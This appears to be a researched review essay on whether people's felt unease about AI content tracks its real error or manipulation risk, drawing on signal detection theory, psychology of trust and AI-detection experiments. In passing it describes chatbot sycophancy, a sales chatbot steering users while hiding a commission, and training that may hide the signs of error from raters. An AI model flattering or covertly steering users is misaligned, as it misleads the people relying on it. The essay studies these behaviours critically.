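# Does felt distrust of AI content track its actual error or risk?

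## What it would mean for distrust to track error or risk

People often feel uneasy about text, images, voices or advice that they know or suspect came from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which travel insurance to buy for a skiing holiday. Within seconds, it recommends one policy in five neat paragraphs and ends by wishing him good snow. He can't find a mistake in the reply, but it feels off, and he closes the window and buys nothing.

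He may have had good cause. The reply may have wrongly stated that the policy covers skiing away from the marked runs. Or every sentence may have been true, but the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on that policy and the reply left out a cheaper one. It is also possible that the reply was sound and he was put off by its neatness, its cheerfulness, or knowing that no person wrote it. These cases might feel the same to him. Distrust like his tracks error or risk if it occurs more often, or more strongly, when content is wrong or manipulative than when it is sound. It is then worth heeding. Otherwise, acting on it is no better than discarding answers at random.

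### Feeling, judgement and reliance

Felt distrust is a negative feeling about content or its source, such as unease, suspicion or discomfort. Uncanniness, or eeriness, is a specific form of it, the unease people feel at something that seems almost but not quite human or natural. Reasoned distrust is a judgement, based on reasons, that content is unreliable. If the man had checked the reply because he remembered the same chatbot misquoting a policy last month, his distrust would have been reasoned, whether or not he also felt anything.

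In practice, it is hard to separate felt distrust from reasoned judgement. Pfänder and Altay note in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) that people who rate news headlines in experiments report relying on intuition and tacit knowledge. A feeling might therefore carry information that the person cannot put into words, as some theories of emotion and judgement predict. The lack of stated reasons does not settle whether the feeling tracks error or risk.

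Distrust is also more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never used a chatbot may neither trust nor distrust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry lists this distinction among the relatively uncontroversial features of distrust, though it deals mainly with trust between people. Questionnaire data on AI support the distinction. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them on the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most. The questionnaire's designers had proposed a single underlying factor, but the answers fitted two factors better, one for trust and one for distrust. A low trust score alone therefore doesn't show that anybody felt uneasy.

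Reliance means acting on a system's output or adopting it, whatever one feels about it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

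People can also rely on AI while distrusting it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI's competence ("It's terrible at math") but relied on it anyway ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option"). Distrust does incline people towards avoidance, and the Stanford entry lists that inclination among its features, but necessity can easily override it. How people use an AI answer is therefore weak evidence of how they feel about it.

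Two well-known failures concern reliance and need not involve any feeling. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system when it is wrong, or to miss problems that it fails to detect. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of a person's, even when the algorithm performs better.

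### Origin, error and manipulation

A feeling of distrust could respond to at least three properties of the content:

- AI origin: the fact that an AI system made the content, whether or not it is accurate.
- Error: a mismatch between the content and the facts, judged by an independent standard.
- Manipulation risk: the chance that the content moves a person's beliefs or choices by bypassing their reasoning or serving a hidden aim.

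AI systems make mistakes, but so do people, so distrust that responds only to AI origin tracks error only if AI texts are false more often than human texts. Suppose that 10% of AI texts and 15% of human texts are false (invented figures), and that a reader gets a bad feeling from every AI text and no human text. Given 100 of each, she distrusts 100 texts, 10 of them false, and accepts 100 texts, 15 of them false. She would accept fewer false texts if she trusted the ones that gave her a bad feeling and distrusted the rest.

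If the two rates are swapped, AI becomes the less accurate source, and she is right to trust it less. But 85 of the 100 texts she rejects are still true, so even perfect detection of AI text is a crude way to detect errors.

An AI label, meaning a notice that AI made the content, may be false, and a reader may react to it without sensing anything in the text.

Error and manipulation risk can also occur without each other. The insurance reply that served a commission contained no false sentences, and a chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty makes an error without manipulating anyone. Some behaviour involves both, notably sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

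Researchers do not always separate error from risk. When Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles on news judgements, they accepted ratings of "manipulativeness" as a measure of perceived accuracy, alongside ratings of credibility and reliability. That is reasonable for news headlines that fact-checkers have marked as false, but it would be a mistake for a chatbot that sells insurance, because it could manipulate customers with true statements.

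Manipulation risk is also harder to establish than origin or error. Who made a text is a matter of record, and a fact-checker can settle many errors. To establish manipulation, a researcher has to know the aim behind the content or observe its effect. One measure of effect is belief shift, the change in a person's rating of a statement over a conversation. But good arguments also shift beliefs, so a shift alone does not show that anything bypassed the person's reasoning.

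### One hundred answers and three readers

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers and 20 of them are wrong. Three readers each read all 100 and mark the ones that feel untrustworthy.

| Reader | Distrusts, of 20 wrong answers | Distrusts, of 80 right answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Share of distrusted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.37 | 40% |
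| B | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |

Discrimination is how much more often a reader distrusts bad content than good content. It depends on the hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers the reader distrusts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers the reader distrusts.

Suppose two readers each judge the same 100 AI answers, 20 of which are wrong. Reader A distrusts 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, so an answer that A distrusts is wrong 40% of the time, twice the rate for the whole set. Reader B distrusts half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, so an answer that B distrusts is wrong 20% of the time, the same as an answer picked at random. B has still caught ten real errors and could give a convincing account of each.

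Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell one kind of thing from another, condenses the two rates into a single number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.842 and z(0.3) is about −0.524. Reader A's d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or roughly 1.37. For B and C the two rates are equal, so d′ is zero.

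The formula rests on a model in which every answer causes some unease. The amounts caused by wrong answers form one bell curve, and the amounts caused by right answers form another. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, a study of misinformation, d′ is the distance between two such curves in standard deviation units. A reader distrusts any answer that causes more unease than some threshold. A warier reader has a lower threshold and so distrusts more answers, both right and wrong, but the curves stay where they are.

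Response bias is that general readiness to distrust or accept, whatever the content. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, compute it as c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Reader B's c is 0 and Reader C's is about 0.84. The two readers differ only in that C is much less ready to distrust.

Studies in this literature are easy to misread because researchers can choose what counts as a hit. Hubeny and colleagues count a true headline that a participant judges true as a hit, which reverses the convention in the table. Reader A's d′ is 1.37 under either convention, but the sign of c flips. A high c therefore indicates a readiness to reject in their study but a reluctance to distrust in the table.

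In their data, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines. They accepted 46% of the true ones and 28% of the false ones, and their average d′ was 0.52, far below Reader A's.

Calibration is the match between the level of distrust or confidence and the actual rate of error. By that measure Reader C looks perfect, because C distrusts 20% of the answers and 20% are wrong, but the answers C distrusts are not the wrong ones. C knows the average error rate but cannot tell which particular answers are errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a paper on how far language models' confidence in their own answers can be used, separates these two abilities and reports that they correlate only weakly for many confidence scores.

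Lee and See make a related distinction between the calibration of trust and its resolution, which is how finely trust differentiates levels of capability. They use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what a system can do, so for them distrust is a mistake by definition. Felt distrust is not necessarily a mistake, because bad content may fully deserve it.

Reader A is badly calibrated, distrusting 40 answers when only 20 are wrong, but is the only one of the three whose distrust helps identify wrong answers. Of the 60 answers that A accepts, 4 are wrong, or about 7%, compared with 20% of the answers that B or C accepts.

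A also throws away 24 good answers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how common errors are. If A's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same but the system made only 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers, A would distrust 16 wrong answers and 294 right ones. Only about one distrusted answer in twenty would then be wrong, even though A's d′ would be unchanged. Pfänder and Altay see the same asymmetry in news. Most of the news people encounter is true, so doubting true stories may damage the accuracy of their beliefs more than believing false ones does.

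Distrust comes in degrees, and researchers who collect graded ratings use other measures of the same two properties, calibration and discrimination. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. To measure calibration, they sorted the ratings into bins and averaged the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. To measure discrimination, they used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

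Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Reader A's yes-or-no verdicts would score 0.75, counting ties as half. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all long superseded, so the figures are weak evidence of how people do with current systems. They do show that the information needed to tell good answers from bad can exist without reaching the reader. Participants were asked to judge probabilities, not to report how they felt.

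### What researchers have to measure

To find out whether felt distrust tracks error or manipulation risk, researchers need:

1. A measure of the feeling, taken for particular pieces of content.
2. A standard of error or manipulation risk that does not depend on the person who has the feeling.
3. Variation in both. Some of the content must be bad and some good, and people must distrust some of it and accept some.

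Many studies supply only one side. A survey may record how uneasy people are about AI without checking a single thing they were uneasy about. An experiment on AI advice may know exactly which advice was wrong and record only whether people took it. Even that can leave out the standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that two common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, do not reveal whether they were right to. (Measures of appropriate reliance repair this by scoring each decision against the truth.)

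Their review started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, though it excluded many of the others for reasons unrelated to those measures, such as having no human participants. Of the 22, five used a standard trust-in-automation questionnaire and four asked about perceived trust. So even studies that measure whether people rely on AI appropriately often don't measure how much they feel they trust it.

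A study of distrust that tests only bad content is as flawed as one with no standard for judging content. Pfänder and Altay give a hypothetical example in which participants in one study accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, while those in another accept 80% of true news and 50% of false news. A researcher who had tested only false stories would conclude that the first group was much better at telling true news from false. But both groups accept true news more often than false news by 30 percentage points and have the same d′, about 0.84, so the first group is only more suspicious. Similarly, a warning about AI can appear to work if people reject more bad answers after seeing it and nobody counts the good answers they also reject.

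The choice of bad items also matters. Most experiments on news take their false stories from fact-checking sites. Pfänder and Altay found three articles whose researchers collected fresh headlines automatically. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief, whereas the overall pattern was a slight lean towards doubt. Findings about felt distrust of glaring AI mistakes may likewise not carry over to the mistakes people actually meet. Because people may also feel uneasy about content simply because it comes from AI, the cleanest design includes both right and wrong content from both AI and people. A study of AI content alone can show whether unease follows error, but not whether it would have followed the same error from a person.

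The independent standard is the hardest item on the list to supply outside a laboratory. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration requires an oracle that can judge whether an output is correct, and that many real decisions have none. Someone can check whether a policy covers skiing off the marked runs, but which policy is best for this man depends on what he wants and on whether he gets injured.

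They add that an AI system may change a user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change the standard by which the user judges it. Researchers studying error can often avoid this problem by asking factual questions. The problem is more serious for manipulation risk, because a person whom a chatbot has successfully steered may sincerely report that its advice was excellent. Researchers therefore cannot use people's own satisfaction as the standard.

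Measuring the feeling is also harder than it looks. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came close to the full design. They showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 AI assessments each, some right and some wrong, of skin lesions with known diagnoses. For each case, participants used three sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed, and how accurate they thought it was. Trust correlated with estimated accuracy at 0.87, and the other two pairs correlated even more closely.

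Participants may not have distinguished the questions, as the researchers suspect. That is at least as likely as people's feelings following their estimates that closely. None of the sliders measured unease. A researcher who asks only how much people trust an answer may just be collecting guesses about its accuracy.

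## When a feeling can serve as evidence

Even with a perfect measure of unease, a researcher would need a reason to expect it to track error or manipulation. Psychologists have several accounts of how a feeling can carry information. They developed these accounts by studying hazardous technologies, moods, strangers and human speakers, so any implications for AI content are inferences.

### The affect heuristic

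Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, propose that people attach good or bad feelings to their mental images of things and consult those feelings when making judgements. This is faster than weighing pros and cons, and the feelings can store real experience. They describe an experiment by the neurologist Antonio Damasio in which people drew cards from four decks, some of which offered large wins but occasional catastrophic losses. Most players learned to avoid those decks, but patients with frontal lobe damage did not, and they also lacked the change in skin conductance that other players showed while merely considering a dangerous deck.

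Someone who has repeatedly been misled by chatbots about visa rules might feel uneasy about the next visa answer, even without remembering any of the earlier ones.

But such feelings can be very coarse. People who dislike a technology tend to judge its risks high and its benefits low, although actual risks and benefits are more likely to rise together, if they are related at all. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues found in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that the inverse relationship between judged risk and benefit grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, and that information about benefits alone changed people's estimates of risk.

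Expertise did not remove the effect. In another study Slovic and colleagues describe, British toxicologists rated 30 chemicals as good or bad, then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. For 95 of the 97 toxicologists, the worse they felt about a chemical, the riskier they judged the tiny dose, even though all these exposures should have looked about equally harmless.

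On this account, a person who feels negatively about AI in general would rate AI content as less accurate, more manipulative and less useful, regardless of what a particular text contains. Such ratings would reflect a response bias against AI as a source and would not distinguish its better outputs from its worse ones.

The bias could also persist after its causes are gone. In one experiment, people learned pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese characters and then preferred the characters with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. The preferences remained even after the researchers told them that the true meanings were neutral words such as "desk". Distrust learned from an early chatbot might likewise persist after the error rate has changed.

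### Feelings as information

*Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) builds on experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983. In this account, people treat how they feel about something as information about it. This works when the thing itself caused the feeling but misleads them when something else did, and people are much better at noticing a feeling than at noticing its source.

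In one experiment, a frightening message had no effect on the attitudes of participants who believed a pill had made them jittery. The message had more effect than usual on those who thought the pill should have calmed them, presumably because they took their fear as stronger evidence.

By the same logic, we should expect unease caused by an AI label or an ugly interface to lower a reader's opinion of an answer until she notices where the unease came from. But a reader who tells herself "I just don't like chatbots" may wrongly dismiss unease caused by the answer's contents. Schwarz adds that people who try to adjust for a suspect feeling usually overcorrect if they have no other information to judge by.

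This theory does not by itself justify trusting one's unease. Schwarz claims that a feeling caused by its object gives valid information about "the person's own response to the target", which is less than information about whether the target is true. Unease at the insurance chatbot's five neat paragraphs was a response to its reply, but it may have had nothing to do with the cover for skiing.

Unease might still help by prompting people to check more carefully. Schwarz reports that people in sad moods attended to whether a persuasive message had strong or weak arguments, while people in happy moods did not. He interprets bad feelings as a signal that a situation is problematic and needs attention to detail. If unease leads the man to read the policy itself, he may find the error even if he was no more likely to feel uneasy about wrong answers than about right ones. In that case, though, he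 would be choosing which answers to check no better than at random.

### Fluency as a cue to truth

The same theory applies when a person feels no unease. Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Familiar material is usually easier to take in, so people tend to treat ease as a sign that a claim is familiar, and familiarity as a sign that other people believe it and that it is true. In an experiment Schwarz cites, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" true when the colours made them easy to read.

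Trusting what sounds familiar or is well written can be a reasonable rule of thumb. If most of what people hear is true, then what they hear often is probably true too. Good prose can also suggest competence, because a person who knows nothing about ski insurance will struggle to write five clear, specific paragraphs about it.

A language model breaks the second link because it learns to produce likely sequences of words, and it can write a false paragraph about ski insurance as smoothly as a true one. If right and wrong answers are equally easy to read, ease of reading contributes nothing to d′ and only makes the reader more willing to accept both. The first link may partly hold, since a statement that conflicts with what a reader knows will still be harder to absorb, however good the grammar.

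Readers can also treat ease of reading as a reason for distrust. Schwarz argues that ease and difficulty have many possible causes, so what people conclude from them depends on which everyday theory they apply. Someone who believes that polish is a mark of AI will find smooth prose suspicious. Her suspicion may then track AI origin quite well without tracking error at all.

### Creepiness and ambiguous threats

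McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the nature of creepiness*, argue that people feel "creeped out" when they cannot tell whether there is something to fear, or what kind of threat it is. A mugger with a gun is terrifying but not creepy, because his intentions are plain. They suggest that the feeling evolved to keep people watchful, and that it errs towards false alarms for the same reason that people startle at a noise in a dark alley. Being frightened by a stray cat does little harm, while ignoring an attacker may lead to serious harm.

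Let p be the chance that a threat is real, M the harm from missing a real threat and F the harm from a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is best to raise the alarm whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, even though most alarms may well be false. An alarm set for attackers would be far too sensitive for a chatbot that might get the date of a treaty wrong, because missing that error does much less harm.

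McAndrew and Koehnke surveyed 1,341 people, about three-quarters of them women. Participants imagined that a trusted friend had just met someone "creepy" and rated how likely that person was to have each of 44 traits or behaviours. They rated watching the friend before approaching at 4.55 out of 5. They also agreed strongly, at 4.33, that creepy people made them uncomfortable because they could not predict their behaviour. The evidence about uncertainty was less clear when participants were asked whether they usually thought they understood a creepy person's intentions. They averaged 2.96, statistically indistinguishable from the neutral midpoint.

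The survey recorded what people find creepy but did not measure danger. The list includes pale skin and long fingers, which are weak evidence that someone is violent. So the survey cannot show that creepiness is a reliable sign of dangerous people, let alone dangerous text.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that content should feel creepy when readers cannot tell what produced it or what it is for. The uncanny valley, the unease people feel at almost-human faces, may be a related case. The theory also implies that creepiness is a poor way to detect plain factual mistakes or sales pitches that pass for neutral advice, because neither seems ambiguous to the reader.

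### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes the most direct argument that people can sense bad information. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, and others sometimes gain by misleading them. Without any defence, listeners would lose so much that they would no longer benefit from listening. Since people keep communicating, Sperber and colleagues infer that they have mental mechanisms for sorting what they hear. They compare these mechanisms to the low-level, mostly unconscious attention that lets pedestrians move through a crowd without colliding, and that rises when something looks wrong.

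Some of this vigilance is directed at the source. A good informant must be both competent and willing to share what she knows. By the age of four, children prefer informants who have been accurate before and can predict that a dishonest one will say false things. The rest is directed at the content. To understand a statement, a listener has to recall related beliefs, and if the statement conflicts with them, the listener starts to doubt one or the other.

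Vigilance towards content should work on AI text as it does on any other text, so readers who already know something about the subject should feel uneasy when the text is wrong. A ski guide might well feel uneasy reading a false statement about marked runs. But people often consult a chatbot because they lack the relevant beliefs, so they have none that an error would contradict.

Vigilance towards the source is harder. Magnus (2025), in *On Trusting Chatbots*, surveys the strategies that people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, goes further with the hypothesis that the optimisation that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that bypass vigilance. By contrast, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*,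 conclude that human defences can still detect attempts at exploitation in AI-generated content, even though people have no evolved mechanism for detecting AI sources. If that is right, people may be able to notice manipulation without noticing that the content came from AI. Intellectual humility, though, is a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, not a feeling of unease.

Even when the speaker is human, people are bad at detecting lies from the speaker's behaviour, according to research reviewed by Sperber and colleagues. This holds for trained observers, and even when the liars are three years old. Sperber and colleagues explain this by arguing that lying benefits the liar only if it goes unnoticed, so liars learn or evolve to show as few signs as possible.

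### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting the failures of intuition, and Gary Klein for documenting its successes among firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but mostly agreed. They conclude that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what turns out to be true. The person must also have a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

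Kahneman and Klein's best example is a group of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that they were relying on real cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. But Kahneman and Klein also hold that nothing in the experience of an intuition distinguishes a correct one from a mistaken one, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

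Some AI errors are visible on the page, such as a column of figures that does not add up, but many are not. Steyvers and colleagues measured one valid cue to error, the model's internal confidence, but readers could not see it.

The cues that readers do have may not last, because new models appear every few months, whereas the babies the nurses cared for did not change in this way. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, recall that text from early versions of GPT, OpenAI's language model, was easy to recognise as machine-made, even in 2020. Those were cues to origin, but cues to error can disappear in the same way. A reader may learn to spot bad answers by their invented book titles, but a newer model may cite real books and misdescribe them.

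Feedback is usually even worse. The man who closed the chatbot's window never learns whether the reply was sound or his distrust was a false alarm. If he had bought the policy, he would have discovered the missing cover only if he got hurt away from the marked runs. Someone who does not notice that a chatbot has steered him gets no feedback at all.

Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where this happens. They give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he infected them. A sycophantic chatbot could similarly mislead a suspicious user. If it apologises and changes its answer whenever he objects, even his wrong hunches will seem correct.

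A programmer who runs AI-written code may see it fail within seconds, hundreds of times a month. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and quick feedback, so her bad feeling about a block of code might deserve real weight. That would not be a reason to give her feelings about medical answers the same weight. Kahneman and Klein note that skill is often uneven even within one profession. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a reader who has learned to sense factual errors may still be unable to sense manipulation. Training experiments have tested a separate question, whether practice with feedback can improve people's judgements about whether content was made by AI.

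### The selection argument

Readers may fail to learn the cues, and training the AI may also remove them.

1. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
2. People tend to mark down answers that make them uneasy, whether the cause is a false statement, a cold tone or an odd phrase.
3. They cannot mark down an error that they do not notice.
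4. Training therefore reduces whatever causes unease, but it reduces errors only where somebody noticed them or where something else in the training corrects them.
5. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones that make nobody uneasy.

Sperber and colleagues explain the difficulty of catching liars in the same way, except that a liar hides the signs on purpose, and here nobody needs to intend any deception. The same pressure could act on manipulation if a company tests several versions of a sales chatbot and keeps whichever sells most, since customers who feel uneasy are less likely to buy.

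In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Readers feel uneasy about 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones. Training then removes 90% of the unease in each group. It may do this only by smoothing the style, or it may also correct each wrong answer that stops causing unease.

| | Wrong answers that cause unease | Right answers that cause unease | d′ | Errors among answers that cause no unease |
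|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 1.09 | 5.3% |
| After smoothing only | 6 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 0.50 | 9.6% |
| After smoothing and correction | 6 of 46 | 18 of 954 | 0.95 | 4.1% |

In all three cases, an answer that causes unease is wrong a quarter of the time. Unease is still as good a warning as ever, but it hardly ever occurs. The value of feeling fine does change. Before training, an answer that caused no unease was about half as likely to be wrong as the average answer, but after smoothing alone, it is almost exactly as likely.

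The bottom row shows the most obvious way the argument could fail. Developers do not have to rely on approval, since they can also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reward correct answers regardless of how they read. If training removes errors about as fast as it removes discomfort, readers are better off than before. Their unease now catches only 6 of the 46 remaining errors, but low discrimination is much less worrying when so few errors remain.

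The argument would also fail if errors left a trace that raters had no reason to dislike. For example, a model might write in slightly more general terms when it lacks information, and raters might not mind. That trace would survive training, and people with good feedback could learn to recognize it. It is uncertain how long the trace would remain useful. Kahneman and Klein point out that public information is unlikely to predict a share's performance, because the price would already reflect it. A well-known sign of AI error might also stop being useful, but only if users came to dislike it and developers responded by removing the sign instead of the error.

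A further objection comes from Sperber's own theory. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues that listeners' vigilance largely explains speakers' honesty. By analogy, suspicious users could force developers to make chatbots more accurate, but only by penalising errors they eventually discover, for instance when a claim on the policy fails. Errors that nobody traces back to the chatbot would escape this pressure too. How far approval rewards comfort over accuracy is an empirical question, and experiments with warm and flattering chatbots bear directly on it.

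### Fitting distrust, and distrust as an objection

The discussion so far treats distrust as a kind of instrument that can be more or less accurate. Some philosophers think it is more than that. In "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996), Karen Jones argued that trust is partly a feeling of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and distrust is the corresponding pessimism. Others treat trust as essentially a belief that somebody is reliable, and on that view unease only accompanies or prompts distrust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* presents the role of goodwill as an open question.

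The dispute matters here because a belief about reliability ought to change when the error rate does. A pessimistic attitude can also affect how someone interprets the evidence. A person who is already pessimistic about a chatbot may attribute a correct answer to luck and see an apology as a tactic.

Jones's view also raises the question of whether it makes sense to distrust a chatbot if it has no goodwill to be pessimistic about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots only if that trust shares important features with trust between people. But people run the insurance chatbot, and pessimism about the goodwill of a company that hides its commission is apt.

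A feeling is fitting when its object is as the feeling presents it. Fear, for example, is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous. A feeling can be fitting on one occasion without being a reliable sign in general. Reader B in the earlier example distrusted right and wrong answers equally often, but B's distrust of ten wrong answers was still fitting. An unfitting feeling can also be a reliable sign. Suppose a chatbot turns curt when its servers are overloaded and makes more mistakes at those times. If a user takes the curtness for contempt and resents it, the resentment is unfitting because there is no contempt, but it is still a reliable sign of error.

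Some people distrust AI content because of how it was made, whether or not they expect it to contain errors. A woman may recoil from an AI-written obituary because she thinks somebody who knew the dead man should have written it, or because the developer trained its model on writers' work without asking them. Evidence that AI obituaries contain fewer wrong dates than human ones would not answer either objection, because neither is about accuracy.

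People who distrust AI content, and researchers who survey them, can easily confuse the two kinds of distrust. The affect heuristic also suggests that one kind can increase the other. For example, a woman who objects to AI obituaries may come to overestimate how often they get the dates wrong. One way to separate the two is to ask what she would think if she learned that every date was correct. She should change her estimate of the error rate, but she could reasonably still object to the obituaries.

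## Experiments on sensing that content was made by AI

AI origin is the easiest of the three properties to test. In the standard experiment, researchers mix items made by people with similar items made by an AI system. Participants classify each item as human or AI and often rate their confidence. If half the items come from AI, someone who guesses at random will be right about 50% of the time.

These experiments measure whether people pick up some difference between AI and human content, which they must do for a feeling to track AI origin. But participants can call an item "AI" without feeling uneasy about it. One may have a vague sense that a portrait is off while another counts the fingers, and both give the same answer.

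### Thirty recent studies

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. The researchers reported no confidence that people could beat chance in 17 of the studies, reported confidence that people could in six, and took no clear position in the other seven. Ramos also extracted 34 accuracy estimates and checked which had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%.

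| Medium | Estimates | Reliably above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Image | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

The bottom row doesn't rule out that some people are very good at recognising AI text. Ramos based the intervals on the number of participants, not the number of judgements they made, and ten of the text studies had 20 participants or fewer. In one of these, two people rated personal statements for a physical therapy programme and identified the AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy. With two raters, the interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so the result does not count as reliably above chance. Basing the intervals on participants is reasonable if the question is about people in general, because two raters' results reveal little about everyone else.

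People may also be much better at detecting AI when they know to look for it. In another study in the review, participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Only 21 people took part, so these figures are rough. Participants in the standard experiment also know that they might encounter AI, but in most everyday reading people have no such warning.

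### Portraits and gut feeling

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, came closest to testing gut feeling directly. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each classified 20 portraits as real or AI. Ten were real photographs from Flickr. Kim and Kim made the other ten in July 2025 with two image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They gave each generator a real photograph, had it write a prompt to recreate the picture, and then ran that prompt through the same generator. Participants received feedback on four practice portraits but not on the 20 test portraits.

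Mean accuracy was 85.2%, and the median was 90%. If participants made both kinds of mistake equally often, their d′ was about 2.1, well above Reader A's 1.37.

After the task, participants used a checklist to report their strategies, one of which was "Feeling/Intuition". Among the 1,330 people who took the test on a phone, those who ticked this option scored 1.92 percentage points higher than those who did not, after adjustment for age, sex and the other strategies. Each of the 20 portraits counted for five points, so the difference was less than half a portrait. The difference was 4.00 points for looking at texture and 2.41 for looking for a painting-like appearance.

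Even that small advantage for intuition is doubtful. Among the 334 people who used a computer, no strategy was reliably linked to accuracy, though a link would have been harder to detect in this smaller group. Among phone users, intuition's link to accuracy disappeared (β = −0.017) when Kim and Kim also controlled for people's confidence, experience of AI and attitude towards it. The strategy data are also flawed, because a fault in the form recorded 202 people as having ticked every strategy.

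The checklist also measures feeling only indirectly, because it records who remembered relying on intuition, not which portraits made them uneasy. Someone might feel uneasy about exactly the AI-generated portraits and then attribute her success to texture.

Attitude towards AI images was unrelated to how accurately people spotted them, with a correlation of −0.010 on phones and 0.033 on computers. The affect heuristic implies that dislike of AI makes people more suspicious, but people who disliked AI images were no better at spotting them in this experiment.

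Confidence correlated with accuracy, at 0.408 on phones and 0.269 on computers. Each participant gave a single confidence rating after finishing all the portraits, so the correlation shows only that people who considered themselves good at the task tended to be better at it. Testing whether people were more likely to be right about the portraits they felt sure of would require a confidence rating for each portrait.

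Accuracy depends heavily on which generator made the images, so an average of 85% is compatible with near-chance results elsewhere. In one study in Ramos's review, 104 adults recognised 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. Kim and Kim found a smaller difference between generators, with phone users correctly classifying 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o ones. About two-thirds of participants said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, a flaw that a later generator may not have.

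The sample probably raised accuracy too. People found the test through online communities and social media and received a score and a playful title at the end, so it may have attracted people who enjoy spotting fakes. Accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 points with each year of age, so an older group would have done worse. Kim and Kim present their result as a snapshot of one set of images and do not claim that people have become better at detection.

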